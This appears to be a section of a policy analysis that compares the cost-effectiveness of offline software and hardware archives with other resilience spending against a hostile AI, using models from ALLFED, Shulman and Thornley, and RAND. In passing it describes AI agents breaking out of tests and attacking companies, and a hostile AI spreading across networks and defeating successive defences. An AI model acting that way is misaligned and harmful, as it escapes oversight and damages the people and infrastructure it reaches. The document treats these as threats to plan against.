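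CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) sets out which agencies would coordinate the response to a cyberattack. CISA would lead the help for victims, the Justice Department and the FBI would pursue the attackers, and an intelligence centre would supply information about them. The plan is, in its own words, "not a step-by-step instruction manual", and according to the draft, the federal government typically plays no part in a private company's own recovery. After a Black attack, a port or a hospital chain would know which agency to call, but it would still have to find clean software and working machines. CISA intends to write further plans for particular contingencies, and a funder could try to persuade it to cover the supply of clean software and machines in one of them.

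American banks went further and organised their own scheme through Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit that the financial industry set up in the mid-2010s. Every night, participating banks copy their customers' essential account records in a standard format and keep the copies in a vault separate from their networks. If a bank cannot restore its systems, another institution can use the records to give people access to their money. The scheme protects local records of the kind that South Korea lost and Maersk nearly lost.

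Open-source software has public funding too. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for the maintenance and security of important open-source projects, announced in January 2026 that it would work with Software Heritage to preserve them. Software Heritage already has complete copies of its collection at partner institutions in Italy and Greece, and a German university is preparing another. Software Heritage's method of fingerprinting files became an international standard in April 2025, so anyone can check a file without trusting the institution that supplied it.

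Together, these projects do much of what a tier-one archive would do, on a far larger scale. But Software Heritage keeps its collection online and constantly adds to it, both of which a keeper worried about a hostile AI would want to avoid. It collects source code and has so far mostly put off collecting ready-to-run packages. Part of its money comes from the French government for a two-year project to turn the collection into better data for training AI models.

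How much of this spending counts towards *F* depends on how well it would work against a hostile AI. If $20 million a year of it does the same job as an archive, the next dollar is better spent on archives only if their *k* is at least a tenth of the other field's, instead of a thousandth. Neglectedness would then be a much weaker argument for funding archives, although it might still apply to whatever the existing programmes leave out.

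### What companies have reason to buy

Companies lose money while their systems are down, so they have good reason to pay for their own backups. A donor who bought the backups for them might save them money but add little protection.

A survey by Cohesity, a company that sells backup and recovery products, suggests that many firms neglect recovery planning even though it is in their own interest. SC Media's *Cyber recovery plans lag behind AI, ransomware threats* reports the answers of more than 3,200 security and technology managers in 11 countries. Only 37% of organisations had worked out the smallest set of applications, data and supporting systems they would need to keep operating, much as Chiu advises factories to do. Only 22% of those had tested it, so about 8% of all the organisations surveyed had a tested plan of this kind. Recovery from actual incidents took nearly twice as long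 as planned, and sometimes more than twice as long.

Fewer than half of the organisations thought they could recover from the actions of a rogue AI agent. Most of the managers who answered had presumably never faced one, and they were probably imagining an assistant that deletes a company's database rather than an AI that has spread across the world's networks.

Cohesity profits when managers worry about recovery, and its vice president for product and solution marketing presented the findings. SC Media doesn't explain how the company chose the people it surveyed. The results on testing are still believable because they fit what happened at Maersk.

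If the survey is roughly right, the cheapest improvement is for companies to test the backups they already own. Insurers and regulators could require this, and each company would get most of the benefit of testing its own backups. A charity might usefully campaign for such testing. But the survey provides no reason to fund an offline archive, since a hospital that has never tested its own backup is unlikely to make good use of someone else's.

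### What no single company has reason to keep

Some items would help thousands of organisations a little, but no single organisation enough to justify paying the whole cost. Suppose a tested set of offline build tools costs $1.4 million to create and keep up to date for twenty years, as the design work and half-time organiser do in the tier-two estimate. If the tools saved each of 2,000 organisations an expected $1,000, the total gain would be $2 million, but each organisation would gain less than a thousandth of the cost. They could share the bill, as the banks did with Sheltered Harbor. That is harder for water companies, clinics and small manufacturers in different countries, which have no common association or regulator to organise it.

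Volunteers and foundations have already produced many of the parts, including the tiny compiler seed and the reproducible builds described earlier. Somebody still has to combine them into a set that works offline on several kinds of old computer, store dated copies permanently, and test the whole process every year with people who didn't design it. This would cost much less than a hundred kits. Infrastructure operators who follow the Australian advice could keep a copy with their own backups and test both together.

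Firmware is harder to archive. The Australian Signals Directorate tells each operator to keep its own backups, but a small water company may have no clean copy of the firmware for a pump controller whose manufacturer has closed. Licences often forbid others from distributing such software, and Software Heritage collects only publicly available code. A shared store would therefore need agreements with manufacturers, and the legal work would probably cost more than the discs.

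The seed vault offers a model for those agreements. Norway owns the building, but each gene bank still owns the boxes it deposits, and nobody else may open them. An international gene bank that lost access to its collection in Syria during the civil war withdrew duplicates from Svalbard in 2015 and 2017 and grew new seed in Lebanon and Morocco. Manufacturers could likewise deposit sealed firmware without publishing it. Unlike the gene bank, though, a manufacturer might no longer exist or be reachable when its deposit was needed, so the contract would also have to allow release without its consent.

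Old hardware is the other gap, because companies have no reason to store computers from before 2020 once they have replaced them, and manufacturers stop making the controllers that go with them. These machines are cheap today because most owners want to get rid of them, but more of them are scrapped every year. Anyone who thinks that later chips might be compromised should buy this part of an archive early, because it could be impossible to get in ten years. Someone who thinks chip tampering is very unlikely can leave out the old machines and pay only for the tools and the firmware.

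## How archives compare with other resilience spending

Money a donor spends on old computers and build tools can't also go to water pumps, power lines or research on controlling AI. The decision rule therefore requires an archive to be worth more than *A*, the value of the best alternative. Five alternatives cover most of the disasters in which people might open an archive. Several would also be useful while a hostile AI was still active, when an archive is least useful.

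### Five other uses for the money

The $5.2 million for a hundred kits could instead pay engineers to fix flaws in the open-source software that most computers run. At the salary assumed for the archive, it would fund about 43 staff-years. Anthropic's scan left maintainers with 455 serious flaws that had been reported to them but not yet patched. If each takes an engineer two days, which is a guess, fixing them all would take about four staff-years and cost $500,000. Few outsiders know a project well enough to change it safely, so money isn't the only obstacle. But a fix immediately protects everyone who installs it, against criminals as well as AI. During an attack by an AI, fixes would leave it fewer machines to break into, although a very capable AI might need only one remaining flaw. The repaired software would also be better to store in an archive.

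Protecting the power supply costs far more. Denkenberger and colleagues cite roughly $20 billion for hardening the American grid against solar storms and HEMP, and put the worldwide cost at around $100 billion. Protection against cyberattacks would cost extra. One large transformer costs several million dollars, so a hundred kits would cost about as much as one or two spare transformers.

Preparing engineers to restart a grid under attack is cheaper. DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent tens of millions of dollars on this through its RADICS programme (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), which aimed to restore power within a week of a cyberattack. Its teams built tools to spot intruders, find out which equipment they had reached, and set up a separate emergency network. In an exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island, engineers had to restart a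 small isolated grid while a team of hackers kept attacking it. The hackers were human, but this is still closer to working against a hostile AI than starting up an archived kit once a year with nobody attacking it.

Water companies, hospitals and power stations could also practise working by hand and without their networks, as the Australian agency recommends. Most of the cost is staff time. If a yearly exercise cost a water company $10,000, a tier-two archive's annual $260,000 would pay for exercises at 26 companies. An AI can't hack a valve that a worker turns by hand, so this would keep water flowing during an attack, unless the pumps had no power or the AI could send robots or human helpers.

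Food matters even more in a long breakdown. Denkenberger and colleagues propose a programme costing $30 million to $50 million to help people eat without industry. About $5 million would buy 4,000 receivers and ten radio stations that can transmit across oceans, so that 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The rest would pay for government plans and for instructions, which the organisers would test on untrained people. Farmers don't need trustworthy computers, so they could use most of this while an AI was active, as long as it left them alone. The radios are more exposed, because an AI could jam them or broadcast false instructions to the receivers. Each receiver also needs a laptop and printer to print copies, and a tier-two kit could supply the laptop.

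The fifth alternative is to prevent the loss of control through alignment research, tighter controls in AI companies, or treaties. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, allow up to $10 billion over a decade for American work on AI safety and governance. Prevention could spare everyone the disaster, but it can't help once a hostile AI is in control.

| Spending | Rough cost | What it protects | While a hostile AI is active |
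|---|---|---|---|
| Tier-two archive | $5.2m over twenty years | Ability to rebuild some computing | Useful only for isolated machines, if the AI misses them |
| Fixing widely used code | About $120,000 per engineer per year | Everyone who installs the fixes | Slows a weaker AI |
| Grid hardening and spares | $20bn for the United States | Electricity | Partly, if operators keep control |
| Tools for restarting a grid | Tens of millions of dollars | Electricity | Designed for use under attack |
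| Manual and isolated operation | Perhaps $10,000 per operator per year | Water, medical care and power locally | Works unless the AI can act physically |
| Food without industry | $30m–$50m | Survival after a long breakdown | Mostly works, but radios are exposed |
| Preventing loss of control | Up to $10bn over a decade | Everything | Too late |

### The ALLFED model

Denkenberger and colleagues have compared the food and radio programme with AI safety research by how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar spent on each preserves. Their model is often called the ALLFED model, after the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

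In simplified form, the value per dollar for one type of disaster is

*G* = *pTLm*/*C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the disaster, *T* the number of years the preparations last, *L* the share of humanity's potential that the disaster would destroy, *m* the share of that loss the preparations would avoid, and *C* their cost. The model adds the results for two disasters, one that stops nearly all the world's industry and one that stops a tenth of it.

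Nobody knows these inputs precisely, so the model gives each a range of values. In the Monte Carlo method, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how widely the results vary. The main version used 32,000 samples and divided each range into equally likely slices, sampling every slice so that it didn't miss the extremes by chance.

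The paper has two sets of inputs. Model 1 relies mainly on Denkenberger's estimates and a poll at an effective altruism conference in 2018. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, supplied the inputs for Model 2. Their averages are far apart:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing nearly all industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of industry | 3% | 0.4% |
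| Long-term potential lost if nearly all industry stops | 16% | 7% |
| Long-term potential lost if a tenth stops | 13% | 0.4% |
| Share of the loss avoided if nearly all industry stops | 40% | 3% |
| Share of the loss avoided if a tenth stops | 12% | 5% |
| Years the preparations last | 25 | 20 |
| Cost | $30m | $50m |

With the averages for a near-total loss of industry, the formula gives a value per dollar about 200 times higher in Model 1 than in Model 2. The biggest single reason is that the preparations would avoid a thirteen times larger share of the loss in Model 1.

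Both models also need a figure for AI safety research. Denkenberger and colleagues adapted an earlier Oxford Prioritisation Project model to estimate what an extra dollar would achieve on top of an expected $3 billion. They compared this with the first, average and last dollars of the industry programme, which they put at about $40 million.

| Dollar spent on preparing for loss of industry | Model 1: value relative to AI safety | Model 1: confidence that it is better | Model 2: value relative to AI safety | Model 2: confidence that it is better |
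|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| Last dollar | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

The 88% and the 50% are for different amounts of spending, because the last dollar is the 30 millionth in Model 1 and the 50 millionth in Model 2.

Model 2's middle row gives 76% confidence that the programme is a better choice than AI safety, but puts its average value at only a fifth as much. This can happen when the other option has a small chance of an enormous benefit. For example, a charity that always saves ten lives will do better 99% of the time than one with a 1% chance of saving 10,000, but the second saves ten times as many on average. For a donor who wants to do the most good on average, the relative values are the better guide, and with Sandberg's inputs they favour AI safety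 over the full programme.

They do support spending a little on the programme first. The model assumes logarithmic returns, as in the earlier example of neglected fields, and the work had received under $100,000 at that point, mostly as volunteers' time, so the next dollar's twentyfold advantage would be gone after about $2 million. Under Model 1, the advantage would last until about $500 million. Readers who cite the paper to support a $40 million programme are therefore relying mostly on Model 1.

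### How far to trust it

Two of the paper's four authors would benefit professionally if donors funded this work. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that two of the four have also published on AI safety and that Model 1 uses outside opinions. But those opinions came from a poll of an audience that had just heard a presentation on the subject. The poll offered ranges instead of exact numbers, and the model recorded "10% to 100%" as 30%. Half the respondents chose that range, so the model treats someone who expected a serious setback the same as someone who expected the end of civilisation.

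Model 1 also assumes a 13% loss to the long-term future if a tenth of industry stops, whereas Sandberg's figure is 0.4%. The 13% comes from a survey in which researchers estimated the effect of a 10% food shortfall. Using it for industry makes the smaller industrial disaster nearly as bad for the long-term future as the one that stops almost all industry.

The model's treatment of AI is also out of date. The paper describes the AI of its time as narrow and gives playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as its example. Since then, AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked real companies. An extra dollar for AI safety research may now be worth more, because the danger is more immediate, or less, because more people work on it. The preparations are also supposed to remain useful for 20 or 25 years. If AI overtakes people within about five years, as Krueger expects, the model's inputs won't describe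 the world for most of that time.

A reader of an earlier draft objected to the claim that one could prefer the industry programme "with 99%-100% confidence". A co-author agreed to present the figure as the model's result, and Denkenberger and colleagues wrote in the revised draft that uncertainty about the model itself would probably lower it. In the published paper, they report that AI safety gave more value for the next dollar only when seven inputs in Model 1, or four in Model 2, were all set to pessimistic values. They left the AI safety half of the model unchanged in that test and didn't run a similar test on the confidence figures.

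The model's main limitation here is that it hardly covers computing archives. The spending it covers is on radios, plans and instructions for growing food. Denkenberger and colleagues considered stockpiling industrial goods but rejected it as much more expensive, an objection that applies more to spare computers than to stored documents. They think one of the first steps should be to collect instructions for making farm tools by hand and give them to governments and radio owners. This collection would resemble a small tier-one archive, but it would be on paper and cover farm tools.

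### A break-even example for an archive

The value of a computing archive can be worked out in a similar way, in dollars. The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. An archive is usable 30% of the time and, when it is usable, reduces the loss by 5%. Its yearly value is

$1 trillion × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.05 = $15 million

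If the disaster is a hostile AI that is still active, the archive might be usable only 1% of the time, which would reduce its value to $0.5 million a year. A tier-two archive would still be worth more than its cost of about $260,000 a year. A tier-three site costs about $1.84 million a year, so it would easily be worth the cost in the first case but not in this one.

These results are too favourable because they assume a 5% reduction in a $1 trillion loss, which is $50 billion. To achieve that, each of a hundred kits would have to prevent $500 million of damage with twenty second-hand computers and a solar panel. The next table shows how large a reduction each tier needs to cover its cost.

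| Tier | Cost per year | Reduction needed if usable 30% of the time | Reduction needed if usable 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: ten sealed copies | $2,800 | 0.001% ($9m) | 0.03% ($280m) |
| Two: a hundred kits | $260,000 | 0.09% ($870m) | 2.6% ($26bn) |
| Three: one staffed site | $1.84m | 0.6% ($6bn) | 18% ($184bn) |

The result therefore depends most on the size of the reduction. If each kit prevented $5 million of damage, the hundred together would reduce the loss by 0.05%. A tier-two archive would then be worth $150,000 a year at 30% usability, which is less than it costs, and only $5,000 a year against an active AI, where usability is 1%. Cutting the reduction from 5% to 0.05% lowers the value a hundredfold, while cutting usability from 30% to 1% lowers it thirtyfold. The cost estimates for tier two matter much less, since the highest is only five times the lowest.

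Tier one needs such a small reduction that it could be worth funding on very weak evidence. But it is the least likely to be usable, because its users have to find a trusted computer themselves. If it had a 1% chance of being usable, it would have to prevent about $280 million of damage in the disaster. Ten boxes of discs might do that if they held the only clean copy of something that thousands of companies needed, but otherwise they almost certainly wouldn't.

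The same calculation works for the alternatives. Suppose 26 water companies practise manual operation for $260,000 a year, and this also reduces the loss by 0.05%, or $500 million. Staff who rehearse every year don't depend on finding a clean copy, so the practice might work 80% of the time, compared with 30% for the archive. It would be worth $400,000 a year, compared with the archive's $150,000, and would also help in ordinary breakdowns. An archive would do better only if it reduced the loss by more than 2.7 times as much. The shared tools that no company has reason to build might do that.

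### How governments value small reductions in risk

Governments already pay for safety measures that will probably never save any particular person. Their economists calculate an average value per life saved from how much people will pay to avoid a slight risk of death, or how much extra they must earn to accept one. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million per life, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

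Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a world of 9 billion people, that would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion, which is more than the measures would cost.

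They consider these assumptions cautious. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, and with the main value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, which they defend by imagining many worlds like ours and saying that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand.

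On their cautious figures, a government should pay $5.2 million for anything that saves about one and a half American lives on average. The illustrative disaster has about a 2% chance of happening over twenty years, and the archive has a 30% chance of being usable if it does, so the chance of both is about 0.6%. To be worth $5.2 million, the archive would therefore have to save around 250 American lives when people used it. A kit that kept a large city's water clean might conceivably do that. But nobody can show that any particular project would not save 250 people in a disaster that has never happened, so a government could justify thousands of cheap projects this way and would still have to choose between them.

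Parts of an archive meant for much later generations need a different justification. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge where survivors could shelter and later rebuild. They think governments should fund these goods only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the total would be $1.65 billion, about 6,000 times the yearly cost of a tier-two archive. Stored alignment research would fit this category, unlike clean software for hospitals, which would help people alive today.

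### The case for layered defence

Instead of looking for the single best measure, a funder could spread money across several lines of defence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg make this case in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They distinguish preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding so that it doesn't become global, and being resilient enough that a global catastrophe doesn't kill everyone. Humanity goes extinct only if all three fail, so the risk is

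*P* = *abc*

where *a* is the chance that prevention fails, *b* the chance that the response then fails, and *c* the chance that resilience fails after that. Halving any of the three halves the total, so a neglected layer can be a good investment even if another seems more important.

Suppose *a* is 10%, *b* is 50% and *c* is 40%, which makes *P* 2%. An archive that lowered *c* by one point, to 39%, would reduce *P* by 0.05 points. Lowering *a* by one point would reduce *P* by 0.2 points, four times as much. The archive would be the better buy only if lowering *c* by one point cost less than a quarter as much as lowering *a* by one point.

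Each layer of defence also makes the others less valuable. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which safer research and better monitoring would each halve the risk from engineered diseases, from 1% to 0.5%. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only 0.25 points. Similarly, if a treaty halved *a* to 5%, the archive's contribution would shrink from 0.05 to 0.025 points. A funder therefore can't add up the benefits of an archive, a treaty and a hardened grid as though each were the only defence.

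Unlike a natural disaster, a hostile AI can seek out the next defence, and whatever let it defeat the first two layers may let it defeat the third. If half the cases in which the first two layers failed involved a superintelligence with its own industry, the archive could help only in the other half. The layers are therefore least independent in the disaster for which people most want an archive. A mix of different defences, such as hand-operated valves and local food, is more likely to include something the AI hasn't already beaten.

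Krueger puts a ban on more powerful AI ahead of other measures, which he thinks may lower the risk of extinction but not to an acceptable level. If he is right, a donor who could help bring about a ban should do that first. A small archive could still be worthwhile if it used money and people that wouldn't otherwise contribute to a ban. A backup engineer, for example, may have little to offer a treaty negotiation. But a foundation with one budget for AI risk faces a choice between the two, as does an official who can raise only one proposal with a minister.

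One reply is that preventing extinction isn't uniquely valuable, even for people who care equally about all generations. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) argue from standard population models that other measures can also bring lasting benefits. This weakens the claim that preventing extinction must always come first, but it gives little support to archives, because a donor persuaded by it could choose any other cause with lasting benefits. It also doesn't answer someone who fears extinction mainly because it would kill everyone now alive.

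### Whether recovery plans weaken prevention

Preparing for a disaster might also make it more likely or more severe. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give an argument of this kind against safety measures in general. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will let her climb higher first, so she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

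They think AI may have the same structure. If a serious failure is bound to happen, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, then those measures make things worse. They don't expect safety work to simply keep pace with the danger, because it depends on fallible people and has to be almost perfect, while causing damage takes no precision.

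The argument depends heavily on the first failure being certain. If safety measures have a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe, the comparison with the climber no longer holds. If the failure is certain, the obvious answer is to persuade her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a ban on some AI research might follow from their argument, which brings them close to Krueger's position.

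An archive would mainly limit the damage from an AI failure rather than prevent the failure. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures to limit damage, unless these encourage people to develop powerful AI faster. They add that such measures could make the timing of failures more variable, which increases the average harm if damage rises ever more steeply over time. For instance, if damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. An archive would have little direct effect on timing, since it stays closed until after the disaster.

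Archives could affect when a hostile AI emerges by changing how people behave. A hundred archives won't make an AI company less careful, but a large national programme might, if ministers could claim that the country would recover from anything. Economists call this moral hazard. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. That is an advantage, but it also increases the moral hazard, because a government may fund resilience without also slowing AI development.

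A small amount of complacency would cancel out an archive's benefit. In the illustrative example, an archive has a 30% chance of being usable and, if usable, prevents 5% of the loss, so it reduces the expected loss by 1.5%. If complacency about the archive made the disaster just over 1.5% more likely, raising the yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 985, the archive would do no good overall. If the archive had only a 1% chance of being usable, a 0.05% increase in the likelihood of disaster would be enough. An archive with a small expected benefit should therefore be promoted modestly.

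Having a backup could also make a disaster less likely. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation might not bother if they knew people could recover, though they accept that people with a backup plan might put less effort into protecting the grid. Model 1 lets moral hazard change the programme's effectiveness by about 3% in either direction, and Model 2 sets it to zero, but neither assumption is based on evidence about how people behave. For hostile AI, Gruetzemacher argues that prepared leaders would order a shutdown sooner, which suggests that the first failure would be smaller. That benefit requires a programme big enough to influence leaders, which would also be the kind most likely to make them complacent. The funder of a large programme could reduce that danger by publishing the archive's limits and test results.

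### RAND's case for resilience as national strategy

Governments may pay for resilience for reasons unrelated to extinction. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper published in July, that resilience would help a country compete. The pentathlon is five races between countries: to build AI as capable as people, use it throughout the economy, lead the world market for it, use it in defence, and avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

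Jackson focuses mainly on futures between abundance and extinction. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting AI agents into many such systems. In a Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. Jackson therefore expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of business, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more.

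A country's net gain from AI is then its benefits minus the cost of these incidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that one country adopts advanced AI two years before another and gains $100 billion a year, but loses $40 billion of that to accidents. The second country gains the same amount but loses only $20 billion a year because it is better prepared. The first is $120 billion ahead after two years, but the second then closes the gap by $20 billion a year and overtakes it eight years after the first adopted AI. A country could therefore lose the race to build AI and still end up better off.

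This argument could persuade officials who would never fund a defence against superintelligence. It also avoids much of the dispute with Krueger, because it makes no claim about how to prevent extinction. But it assumes that the benefits of AI are large and that the incidents are survivable. A finance minister could accept all of it and still see no reason to slow down, the response Cappelen and colleagues worry about.

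Jackson wants individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local governments to contribute to resilience, much as they did to civil defence. That proposal supports most of the alternatives better than it supports archives. Quick patching, tested backups and the ability to keep working by hand help companies through frequent incidents of moderate size. An archive built for a day when nobody trusts any vendor would go unused in nearly all of them. The shared build tools and manufacturers' firmware are an exception, because a small water company might need them after an ordinary AI accident as well as after an attack.
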